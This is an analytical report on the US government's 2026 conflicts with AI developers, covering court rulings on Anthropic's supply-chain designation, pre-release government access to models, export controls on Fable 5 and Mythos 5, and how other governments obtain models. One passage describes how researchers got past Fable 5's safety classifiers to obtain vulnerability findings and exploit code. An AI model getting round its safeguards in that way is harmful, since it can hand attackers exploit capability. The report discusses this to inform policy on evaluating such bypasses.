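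Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. CCIA's members have an interest in a narrow definition.

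Thayer objects to suppliers that keep control over lawful military uses. That is a good argument for replacing Claude, but it doesn't show that Congress meant to treat a disagreement over terms as a supply-chain threat.

### Where the rulings conflict

The two rulings' readings of the statutes are compatible. Lin decided that Anthropic was not an "adversary" that might subvert a system, while Katsas decided that it was a "person" that might manipulate a product. He wrote that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the narrower law. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported that the government had made the same point on September 3, calling the designations "distinct agency actions".

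The two rulings can also coexist in practice. Lin struck down orders that covered the whole government and private business unrelated to the military, and the D.C. Circuit did not uphold those orders. It upheld an exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, and Lin never required the Pentagon to use Claude.

The findings on motive are much harder to reconcile. Hegseth signed both designations on March 3, and the Pentagon defended both with Michael's memorandum. Lin concluded that Hegseth acted to punish public criticism, but the D.C. Circuit concluded that he acted because the developer refused a term. Nothing in either ruling suggests that he had a different reason for each designation, though he could have.

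The courts conflict partly because they counted different things as speech. The D.C. Circuit contrasted the refusal with Anthropic's general advocacy, its "support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology". Lin focused on the company's public criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations. Hegseth could have been furious about Amodei's statements to the press without caring about his views on regulation. That makes the findings less contradictory, but the D.C. Circuit still has no good answer to Michael's complaints about the press.

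Both motives were probably present. The refusal explains why the Pentagon wanted to replace Claude, and anger at the public criticism helps explain why the government went much further. If so, Lin was right about the government-wide order and the ban on commerce. The narrower exclusion is harder to judge, because Hegseth had threatened it as the penalty for refusing the term.

The courts also disagree about how urgent the situation was during the same few days in March. Lin saw no reason to act before hearing from Anthropic, but the D.C. Circuit did. Neither court has to follow the other. Lin is bound by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, so only the Supreme Court could impose one answer on both.

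### Rehearing and appeals

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives Hegseth and other officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. It also says that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the panel's decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent, the D.C. Circuit's own cases and Lin's ruling.

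*Hesai* looks like one of the most useful of those cases for Anthropic. In that case, the D.C. Circuit refused to presume that a chance to respond before the final decision would have made no difference. Five weeks later, the majority in Anthropic's case called a similar omission harmless. The later exchange of documents may distinguish the two cases, but the full court could reasonably want to explain the difference.

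A majority of the D.C. Circuit's active judges must vote to rehear a case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts they probably will, because the court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and courts rarely grant such requests. The petition was still pending when he wrote on November 20.

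In California, the government appealed Lin's temporary order on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay. The Ninth Circuit then paused the appeal, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's final judgment has since made the temporary order much less important. The government was expected to appeal that judgment too, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

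### What a supplier can lose, and what it keeps

As long as the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier that insists on limits the law doesn't require. It doesn't have to prove that the supplier means harm, and if it claims urgency, it may be able to hear the supplier's objections after the exclusion takes effect. The exclusion covers the Pentagon's own systems and other contractors' work for the department. The heads of other agencies have the same power under the 2018 law, but they would each have to make their own findings.

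The Pentagon can't extend the exclusion to a contractor's unrelated business. A consulting firm that advises both the army and a bank, for example, can't use Claude in its work for the army but can use it to analyse the bank's loans. Lin's injunction also stops the agencies she ruled against from carrying out Trump's order, though any of them may choose another model for ordinary reasons, such as price or quality.

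In practice, contractors may exclude Claude from more of their work than the law requires. The consulting firm may find it simpler to drop Claude altogether than to prove that nobody used it on the army's contract. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The Pentagon can therefore get some of the effect of Hegseth's illegal ban without imposing such a ban.

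A supplier may still refuse a term, leave the military market, sell to everyone else and criticise the government. Both courts agreed that the First Amendment protects advocacy on AI safety, so a designation based only on a company's opinions would be unlawful. That motive is hard to prove when a developer refuses a term and also explains its refusal in public, because the government could be acting on the refusal, which is a lawful reason, or on the public statement, which is not. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* predicts that contractors will become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon.

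A developer can reduce its risk by settling its red lines before the military starts to depend on its model. The Pentagon would then have less reason to call the limits a threat, because it could buy another model. But this wouldn't fully protect the developer, since Anthropic's two restrictions were in its terms from the beginning and the Pentagon worked under them until it decided it wanted different ones.

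## How do governments get models before release?

A government can also get pre-release access to a frontier model, which lets officials test or use it before the public can. This access doesn't require a purchase contract, so a developer can grant it without discussing "any lawful use". Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to such access for testing. In 2026 the US government also began to influence who else could have a new model, and when.

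### Mythos

Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to a small group of partners, including large technology firms and banks. On June 2 Anthropic said it had added another 150 organisations, according to Fortune (2026).

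CNBC's report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided which companies and agencies received their most powerful models. Even an agency with a large budget needed Anthropic's approval to get its Mythos model.

The NSA, part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model, while the department was still removing Claude. The six-month phase-out explains why some staff still had older versions of Claude, but not why the NSA would adopt a new model.

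A defender of the Pentagon could say that searching software for flaws is less risky than choosing targets, because an engineer can check any flaw Mythos reports and the agency can run the model on a copy of the code, away from live systems. But a saboteur could do serious damage by having the model overlook a flaw, since nobody would notice the omission. Judge Lin counted the government's continuing talks about Mythos as evidence that it didn't really fear sabotage. The talks at least suggest that some officials thought the model was worth whatever risk they saw in Anthropic.

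Mythos also changed the White House's approach to AI. Trump began his term by removing constraints on developers, but by May his staff were preparing to act as "gatekeeper" for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

### The June 2 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to set up a system for the most capable models. The NSA's director decides how strong a model's hacking abilities must be for it to count as a "covered frontier model", using classified tests. Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

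- ask whether a model still in development is covered
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners

The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. If partners then had the model for two weeks before the public launch, the government could have had it for more than six weeks by that point. A draft from May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

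Trump did not specify what the government may do with a model during that time. Measuring the model's abilities would be testing, but an agency could also use the model to search for flaws in its own networks or in an adversary's software. The order makes access subject to "use" requirements, along with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. Depending on the details of the framework, the "use" requirements might let a developer limit the government to testing, or even keep its red lines in place.

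Trump also disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security pointed out that he couldn't have created one without a new or existing law that allowed it. The disclaimer covers only the section on frontier models, and elsewhere the order preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including export control.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* described it as showing little interest in regulating the industry. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought that the design was workable but that Trump should have made it mandatory.

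### The withdrawal of two models

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic said it would deploy Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

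Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026). The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, because export law can treat sharing technology with them as an export. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

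Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that extending export controls to AI models and access to them is unprecedented. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

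The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

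Anthropic called this a minor "jailbreak" (a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards). It had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, to leave a margin for error, so a user could get past a classifier without reaching anything dangerous. The company argued that the Amazon researchers had done only this, and that no one had found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of attacks.

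Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports an account from the administration that is less favourable to Anthropic. The administration said that Amazon had raised concerns and that Anthropic had not responded seriously. The government had reason to worry about any bypass of the safeguards on such a capable model, since one may lead to others. Most of the evidence that this bypass was harmless comes from Anthropic.

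Even so, the order was badly matched to the problem. It did not forbid access by American criminals, who could have used the same technique. It also covered Mythos 5, although the Amazon report concerned Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt" new releases. It supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute.

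### What the government got in return

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for approved organisations on a list that he could change "at any time". The list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day.

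Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though the classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick's letter listed broader commitments. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick could restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

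Anthropic published a longer list of promises. It promised designated agencies early access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with its engineers working alongside the government's testers. It also promised to share its reports on misuse before publishing them and to set aside computing power for government research. Some of this continued work it was already doing with the government.

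None of the reported commitments required Anthropic to accept "any lawful use" or give up its red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government got earlier access, more information and a say in future releases, which differ from what the Pentagon had demanded in February. But the controls gave officials more power over Anthropic than requests had. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

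OpenAI was more accommodating. It showed the government its plans and GPT-5.6's capabilities in advance. It had planned to release the model to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news". OpenAI said such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE (2026). On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. There is no public evidence that the government asked for anything beyond the preview, the limited release and the partners' names.

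### Is this licensing?

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. He points out that OpenAI received its request just after the government had shut down Anthropic's models, and reasons that every developer now knows what may happen if it refuses.

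The opposing view is that this is security testing with a few delays. Developers were sharing models with government testers before 2026, and the June order covers only models' hacking abilities. OpenAI waited less than two weeks for its go-ahead. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases.

Anthropic was subject to licensing in the ordinary sense, because for more than two weeks it needed a government licence to give foreigners its models. OpenAI's case is less clear. It could legally have ignored the request, but Lutnick could have sent it the same kind of letter. The official's denial is also hard to reconcile with CNBC's report that the administration had begun dictating which organisations could have new models. Choosing a model's users and release date goes beyond a tester's job of reporting what the model can do and how well its safeguards work.

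Conner is therefore right about how the government treated these two companies in June. The evidence for an industry-wide licensing system is weaker, because neither case shows that every developer needs permission for every covered model. The worst abuses he describes are hypothetical, such as the government giving one political party early access to a model before an election and denying it to the other.

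The question is hard to settle because the voluntary framework is secret. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but declined to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or who had access to the framework itself. An ordinary licensing law would at least give developers published criteria and usually a way to appeal.

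The James Madison Institute warns that a government that can keep a developer from earning revenue can extract concessions. An administration that couldn't get "any lawful use" through a purchase contract could demand it in exchange for a timely launch. The known terms for Anthropic and OpenAI contain no such demand, but the framework could contain one without the public knowing.

A shared standard for judging jailbreaks would reduce the government's discretion. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things. But the companies are writing the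 standard for judging their own products, so the government would have good reason to check the scores itself.

### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. They were described as "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves".

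On December 3, after its AI task force met the companies, the White House announced the accord's first deadlines. One of the task force's vice chairs is Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

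These commitments add safety duties, and none of those with deadlines gives the government access to a model. But the duties are mostly to set up processes, so a company could hire an auditor in December, adopt lenient standards in January and still meet every deadline. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, also calls for rules for auditors, so that careful audit firms don't lose work to careless ones. He has a business interest in such rules, but his concern is reasonable, because a company that chooses its own auditor can choose an undemanding one.

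The June order, by contrast, provides for government access to models without requiring developers to make them safer. Only the terms for Anthropic combine safety duties with a legal threat.

| | Government access | Safety duties | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 order | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | None | No penalty in the order |
| June 30 terms for Anthropic | Cooperation on protocols for current and future models; early access promised separately | Address security risks and report malicious activity | Commerce can restore export controls |
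| September accord | None in the dated commitments | Safety team, auditor, internal standards and board review | No legal penalty |

### The US and UK institutes

Two government institutes do much of the technical testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI).

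Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency. Under the June order, NIST's director is consulted, but the NSA decides which models are covered. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the new assessments may build on CAISI's existing ones.

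Anthropic named the US government and AISI among those who tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. They, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. This didn't prevent the June 12 order, so a developer can cooperate with pre-release testing and still lose its model three days after launch. CAISI later tested the original safeguards and the new classifier. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

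The institutes differ mainly in what their governments can do with the results. CAISI belongs to the department that shut down Fable 5, so its findings could affect whether an American developer may keep selling a model. Developers therefore have a strong reason to fix the weaknesses CAISI finds, but also a reason to be guarded about those it hasn't found. The British government can't use US export controls against them, so they risk less by being candid with AISI.

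AISI's access also depends on US policy. The June 12 order barred foreign nationals anywhere from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence, with no general exception for allied governments' safety testers. According to Conner, the administration has not said whether the new framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

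## On what terms do other governments obtain models?

The US government could threaten Anthropic because it is a large customer with legal power over American companies. Most governments have neither advantage over the leading developers. Britain has offered to cooperate with developers and welcome them in London, while France buys from a French company. Israel obtained favourable contract terms before it depended on its suppliers. The Chinese military can download models that developers have published.

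### Britain: agreements without a purchase

Britain has signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory. The memoranda are not legally binding, and none is a purchase agreement.

The first agreement, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), dates from February. The two sides agreed to explore how AI could help people find government services online, and to continue Anthropic's research with the AI Security Institute. The July agreement, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), is broader, covering data centres and a new programme for sharing technical information. It lists "defence and security" among the possible areas of collaboration.

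Google DeepMind made the most specific promises. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which runs for 36 months, the company will give the AI Security Institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models and British scientists priority access to its research tools. Google will also explore a "Gemini for Government" offer, but the memorandum creates no financial commitments and gives the company no advantage in bidding for contracts.

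The memoranda contain neither an "any lawful use" term nor a developer's red lines, and neither is needed, because the memoranda don't deliver a model to any department. Those questions arise in later contracts, and the known British uses are unlikely to cause a dispute over them. The technology department chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, which will first help people find work and training. Officials also use OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort public responses to consultations, according to the UK government's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*. Britain's dealings with the three companies are therefore little evidence of how it would react if one of them refused a military use.

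After the Pentagon dispute, Britain tried to attract Anthropic. Reuters' *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT says* (2026) describes proposals ranging from a bigger London office to a second stock market listing. The technology department drew them up with Downing Street's support and planned to present them to Amodei in late May, according to National Technology's *UK targets Anthropic expansion after US defence dispute*. In April, before the planned presentation, Anthropic announced London office space for 800 people, as The National's *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* (2026) reports. The timing makes it hard to tell how much the British offer mattered. Australia also pursued the company, and the Australian Government (2026) published its own memorandum with Anthropic on April 1.

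In June, when the US government barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Britain lost access along with every other foreign country. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, lobbied for an exemption. *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) cites a source who said there was "zero chance" of special treatment. US officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the restrictions for all countries at once, which they did two weeks later. Britain had built a good relationship with Anthropic, but the decision was the US government's. Anthropic's London office could not have helped, since the order covered even the company's own foreign employees.

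Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* (2026) reports concern that Britain relies too heavily on American technology. The British government has begun to pay for alternatives, and on December 2 it announced a £3.1 million contract with Arondite, a British defence company whose software the Royal Navy and an army brigade already use to run missions. The UK government's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) says Arondite will let the military swap one supplier's model for another's without replacing the underlying systems. Under a second contract, worth £2 million over 18 months, Doubleword will give the government access to open-weight models on British infrastructure.

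These contracts are small, but they address the weakness that the June order exposed. A ministry that can change models within days is less vulnerable to any one supplier's terms, or to a foreign government's order to that supplier, though it still needs another model that is good enough.

### France: a supplier that claims no say

France has its own developer, Mistral AI, which was founded in Paris in 2023. It publishes many of its models' weights and also sells software and services. The French armed forces ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, signed a preliminary agreement with the company in March 2025, according to the Ministère des Armées. A three-year framework agreement of undisclosed value followed that December. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* reports that the agreement covers the armed services and several public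 bodies, including the atomic energy commission and the navy's hydrographic service.

Under the agreement, the models run on French infrastructure, and Mistral can train them further on defence data, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that for such customers the company usually installs its software on the customer's own machines and charges a licence fee, plus fees for services. Once a model is running inside the ministry, Mistral therefore has about as little technical control over it as Anthropic has over Claude Gov.

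Mistral asks for less than Anthropic does. Mensch testified under oath, in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), that Mistral claims no right to oversee what the armed forces ministry does with its products. He said Mistral's duty is to explain how reliable the tools are, and the army should decide how to use them because it has democratic legitimacy and a company does not. He repeated the point to journalists two weeks later: "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business" (AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026)).

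France thus got roughly what the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic, without a dispute. Mensch's argument is much like Thayer's, but Mistral also has good commercial reason to reassure governments, its largest potential customers. Defence brings in 10 to 15 percent of Mistral's revenue, and at the same hearing Mensch urged European governments to direct more public spending to European AI.

Mensch does reserve Mistral's right to choose whom it works with. The company has contracts with the armed forces of France, Singapore and Luxembourg. Choosing its customers is a real but crude limit on how its models are used. If Mistral later objected to one thing a customer was doing, it could refuse the next contract, but by its own principle it could not ask the customer to stop.

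Any limits on use in France therefore have to come from the state. In 2021 the defence ministry's ethics committee advised against fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted weapons with some autonomous functions under human command. Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral designs its products so that people make the important decisions. He also called AI in autonomous systems indispensable for deterring an army like Russia's, which he said makes massive use of it in drones. AFP notes that Mistral's smaller models could be built into drones.

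The work already goes beyond paperwork. Thierry (2026), in *Un véritable changement de paradigme*, lists drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running a robotic combat unit called Pendragon. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) also describes joint research on robotics and embedded systems, meaning models that run inside a device.

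On June 16, 2026, the French government also required civil servants to use a French model and barred them from tools such as ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026). The change came four days after the US order against Anthropic, so the government must have prepared most of it before the order. The order still gave the government an argument for the change, at a time when Britain was asking Washington for an exemption.

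In exchange for this independence, France gets less capable models. Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral's models could find every software vulnerability publicly credited to Anthropic's Mythos. He gave no test results, and a flaw is easier to find once someone has described it. He also said that nobody could contemplate letting Mythos scan the French army's code. That may be wise, but France's adversaries could then be searching for flaws with a better tool than its defenders have.

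The independence is also incomplete. Asked how Europe could compete, Mensch said it obviously could not without depending on non-European companies. A ministry that relies on one French supplier can also find it hard to switch to another. France's arms procurement agency is reviewing its contract clauses to require open architectures, into which it can fit AI from start-ups or AMIAD, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026).

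### Israel: why Microsoft could stop

In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit had collected millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank, and much of the data was stored in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands.

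Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He cited a rule in Microsoft's standard terms against using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, continued.

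This is the clearest case of a supplier enforcing a use restriction against a military customer, but such enforcement can depend heavily on luck. Microsoft does not read its customers' data, and a review it published in May had found no evidence that the military was breaking its terms. It acted only after journalists, relying on leaks, told it where to look. Even then, its investigators examined Microsoft's own business records, not the stored calls.

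In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government, including its military. The Guardian and its partners reported in October 2025, from leaked finance ministry documents, that the companies may not restrict how Israeli agencies use their products, and may not suspend service even if an agency breaks their terms of service. Doing either would expose them to financial penalties and a lawsuit. Israeli officials had foreseen that employees, shareholders or foreign courts might press the companies to withdraw.

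Google disputes part of this account. It has said that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus, and that the contract is not aimed at sensitive military or intelligence work. Both accounts could be true if Google's policy formally applies but the contract gives Google no remedy when the customer breaks it.

All three companies run the computers that hold the customer's data, so all three are technically able to switch a service off. Microsoft could do so lawfully because its terms with Unit 8200 allowed it. Under the reported Nimbus terms, Google or Amazon would be breaking a contract. Location probably matters too. Nimbus requires data centres inside Israel, where an Israeli court could order the companies to keep them running, while the data that Microsoft acted on was in the Netherlands.

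Israel's bargaining position was strongest before it signed. Several large companies wanted the contract, and according to the Guardian's sources, Microsoft's bid suffered because the company rejected some of Israel's demands. Israel made something close to an "any lawful use" term a condition of the tender, and so secured it five years before Hegseth's memorandum, despite being a much smaller country than the United States. Israel's term may be the stronger one, since its reported wording doesn't depend on whether a use is lawful.

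Microsoft's withdrawal had a limited effect on the surveillance. Unit 8200 reportedly moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August report and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Amazon had promised not to refuse service.

### China: what the procurement records show

The Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes many of its tenders, and these show interest in DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that releases its models' weights. *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (Reuters, 2025) reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records and found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's rival model.

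A US official had given Reuters a much higher figure that June, saying that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers. The official was counting a larger group of organisations, and Reuters could not verify the number. A tender shows what a unit wants to buy, but not whether the unit received it or whether it works.

Some of the intended uses are military. In February 2025, Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, unveiled a vehicle that uses DeepSeek's model to drive itself on combat-support missions. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. This comparison measures speed, not the quality of the assessments.

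None of this proves that DeepSeek is working with the military, because anyone can download its models and a contractor can build one into a product without telling the company. The US official did allege that DeepSeek itself had provided services to PLA research institutions, but released no evidence.

DeepSeek's licence for its earlier models, including V3 in December 2024, forbade "military use in any way". A month later, DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence with no limits on use. It may only have wanted a simpler licence that programmers already knew. The ban would have been hard to enforce against the PLA anyway, because DeepSeek could not see who was running its models or stop them.

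A Chinese developer can decline to bid for a military contract and keep its weights private, but it would find it much harder to refuse a direct request from the state. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. A company that objected would have to rely on courts that answer to the Communist Party, whereas Anthropic could sue the Pentagon and win a ruling against the president's order.

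One company's refusal would also make little difference to the PLA. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024 and found that more than 1,500 organisations had won at least one contract. With so many suppliers and several strong open-weight models, the PLA isn't dependent on one developer in the way that worried the Pentagon in February 2026.

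### Open weights as a way round a supplier's terms

Any government can use the same route. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a government that holds a model's weights "commands the capability on its own terms". Neither the publisher nor the publisher's own government can switch the model off.

The publisher's written terms may still apply, but they bind only users who respect them. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had built a military intelligence tool from Meta's Llama, whose terms then prohibited military use. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but could do nothing more about it. A few days later, Meta made an exception that gave the US military, which has to respect a licence, access to the same models.

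Current estimates don't support Grogan's other claim, that open models have caught up with closed ones and a government therefore gives up nothing by choosing them. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. The gap may be wider in the areas that matter most to a military. Epoch AI, a research group, put the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months in October 2026.

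A gap of three to six months between open and closed models may matter less to a government than it seems to. A closed model has to pass tests and security approval before it runs on a classified network, and if that takes four months, the model will have lost much of its lead before anyone can use it. A government could test an open model in the meantime, though it would need its own staff to do so. An older model is good enough for sorting documents, but six months could decide a contest between one side's hacking tools and the other's defences.

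Choosing between the Chinese and the American model also involves trust. A Western military that used Kimi would run the risk of hidden behaviour that the Pentagon's lawyers raised against Anthropic, and Kimi's developer is subject to China's intelligence law. If the military used only American models to avoid that risk, the gap would double, according to Raschka's figures.

The government also has to buy the computers, run the model, fix its faults and add whatever safeguards it wants, all of which a supplier would otherwise do. Open weights protect a government from losing the model it has, but it still depends on somebody choosing to publish a better one. If a publisher stopped releasing weights and the government had no other source, a model three months behind closed models today would be 15 months behind in a year, assuming that closed models kept improving at the same pace.

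### Leverage, control and limits compared

Money and size explain these bargains less well than one might expect. Britain has a larger economy than Israel but got no binding promises from its memoranda. Israel, which had a contract to award and set its conditions first, reportedly obtained stricter terms from Google than the Pentagon did. Who runs the model matters as much, because Microsoft's restriction took effect only on computers that Microsoft operated.

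| Case | The government's leverage | Who controls the running model or service | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, memoranda | Research cooperation, a welcome for investment | The developer, subject to US export law | None set, since the memoranda supply no model |
| France, Mistral | A domestic supplier that wants public contracts | The armed forces ministry | Set by the state; Mistral claims no say |
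| Israel, Microsoft | An ordinary customer | Microsoft | Microsoft's standard terms, which it enforced in 2025 |
| Israel, Nimbus | A $1.2 billion tender with competing bidders | Google and Amazon, in data centres inside Israel | Reportedly none that the companies may enforce |
| China, open-weight models | Legal power over developers, many suppliers | The military or its contractor | Set by the state |
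| Any government with open weights | No need for the developer's cooperation | The government | The licence, if the government respects it |

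## What happened to developers' safety commitments?

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and kept its two red lines, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the same week, it dropped an older promise to hold back any model it could not make safe enough, though little besides the timing connects the two decisions. The older promise restricted Anthropic itself, while the red lines restrict what a customer may do with Claude.

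### Red lines before and after the refusal

OpenAI and Google had dropped their broad bans on military work before 2026, so Anthropic began the dispute with the firmest public position. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies". Anthropic later told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that giving up the two limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Anthropic had offered to drop most of its other restrictions on military use, but the deal fell through, so it is unclear whether Anthropic ever dropped them.

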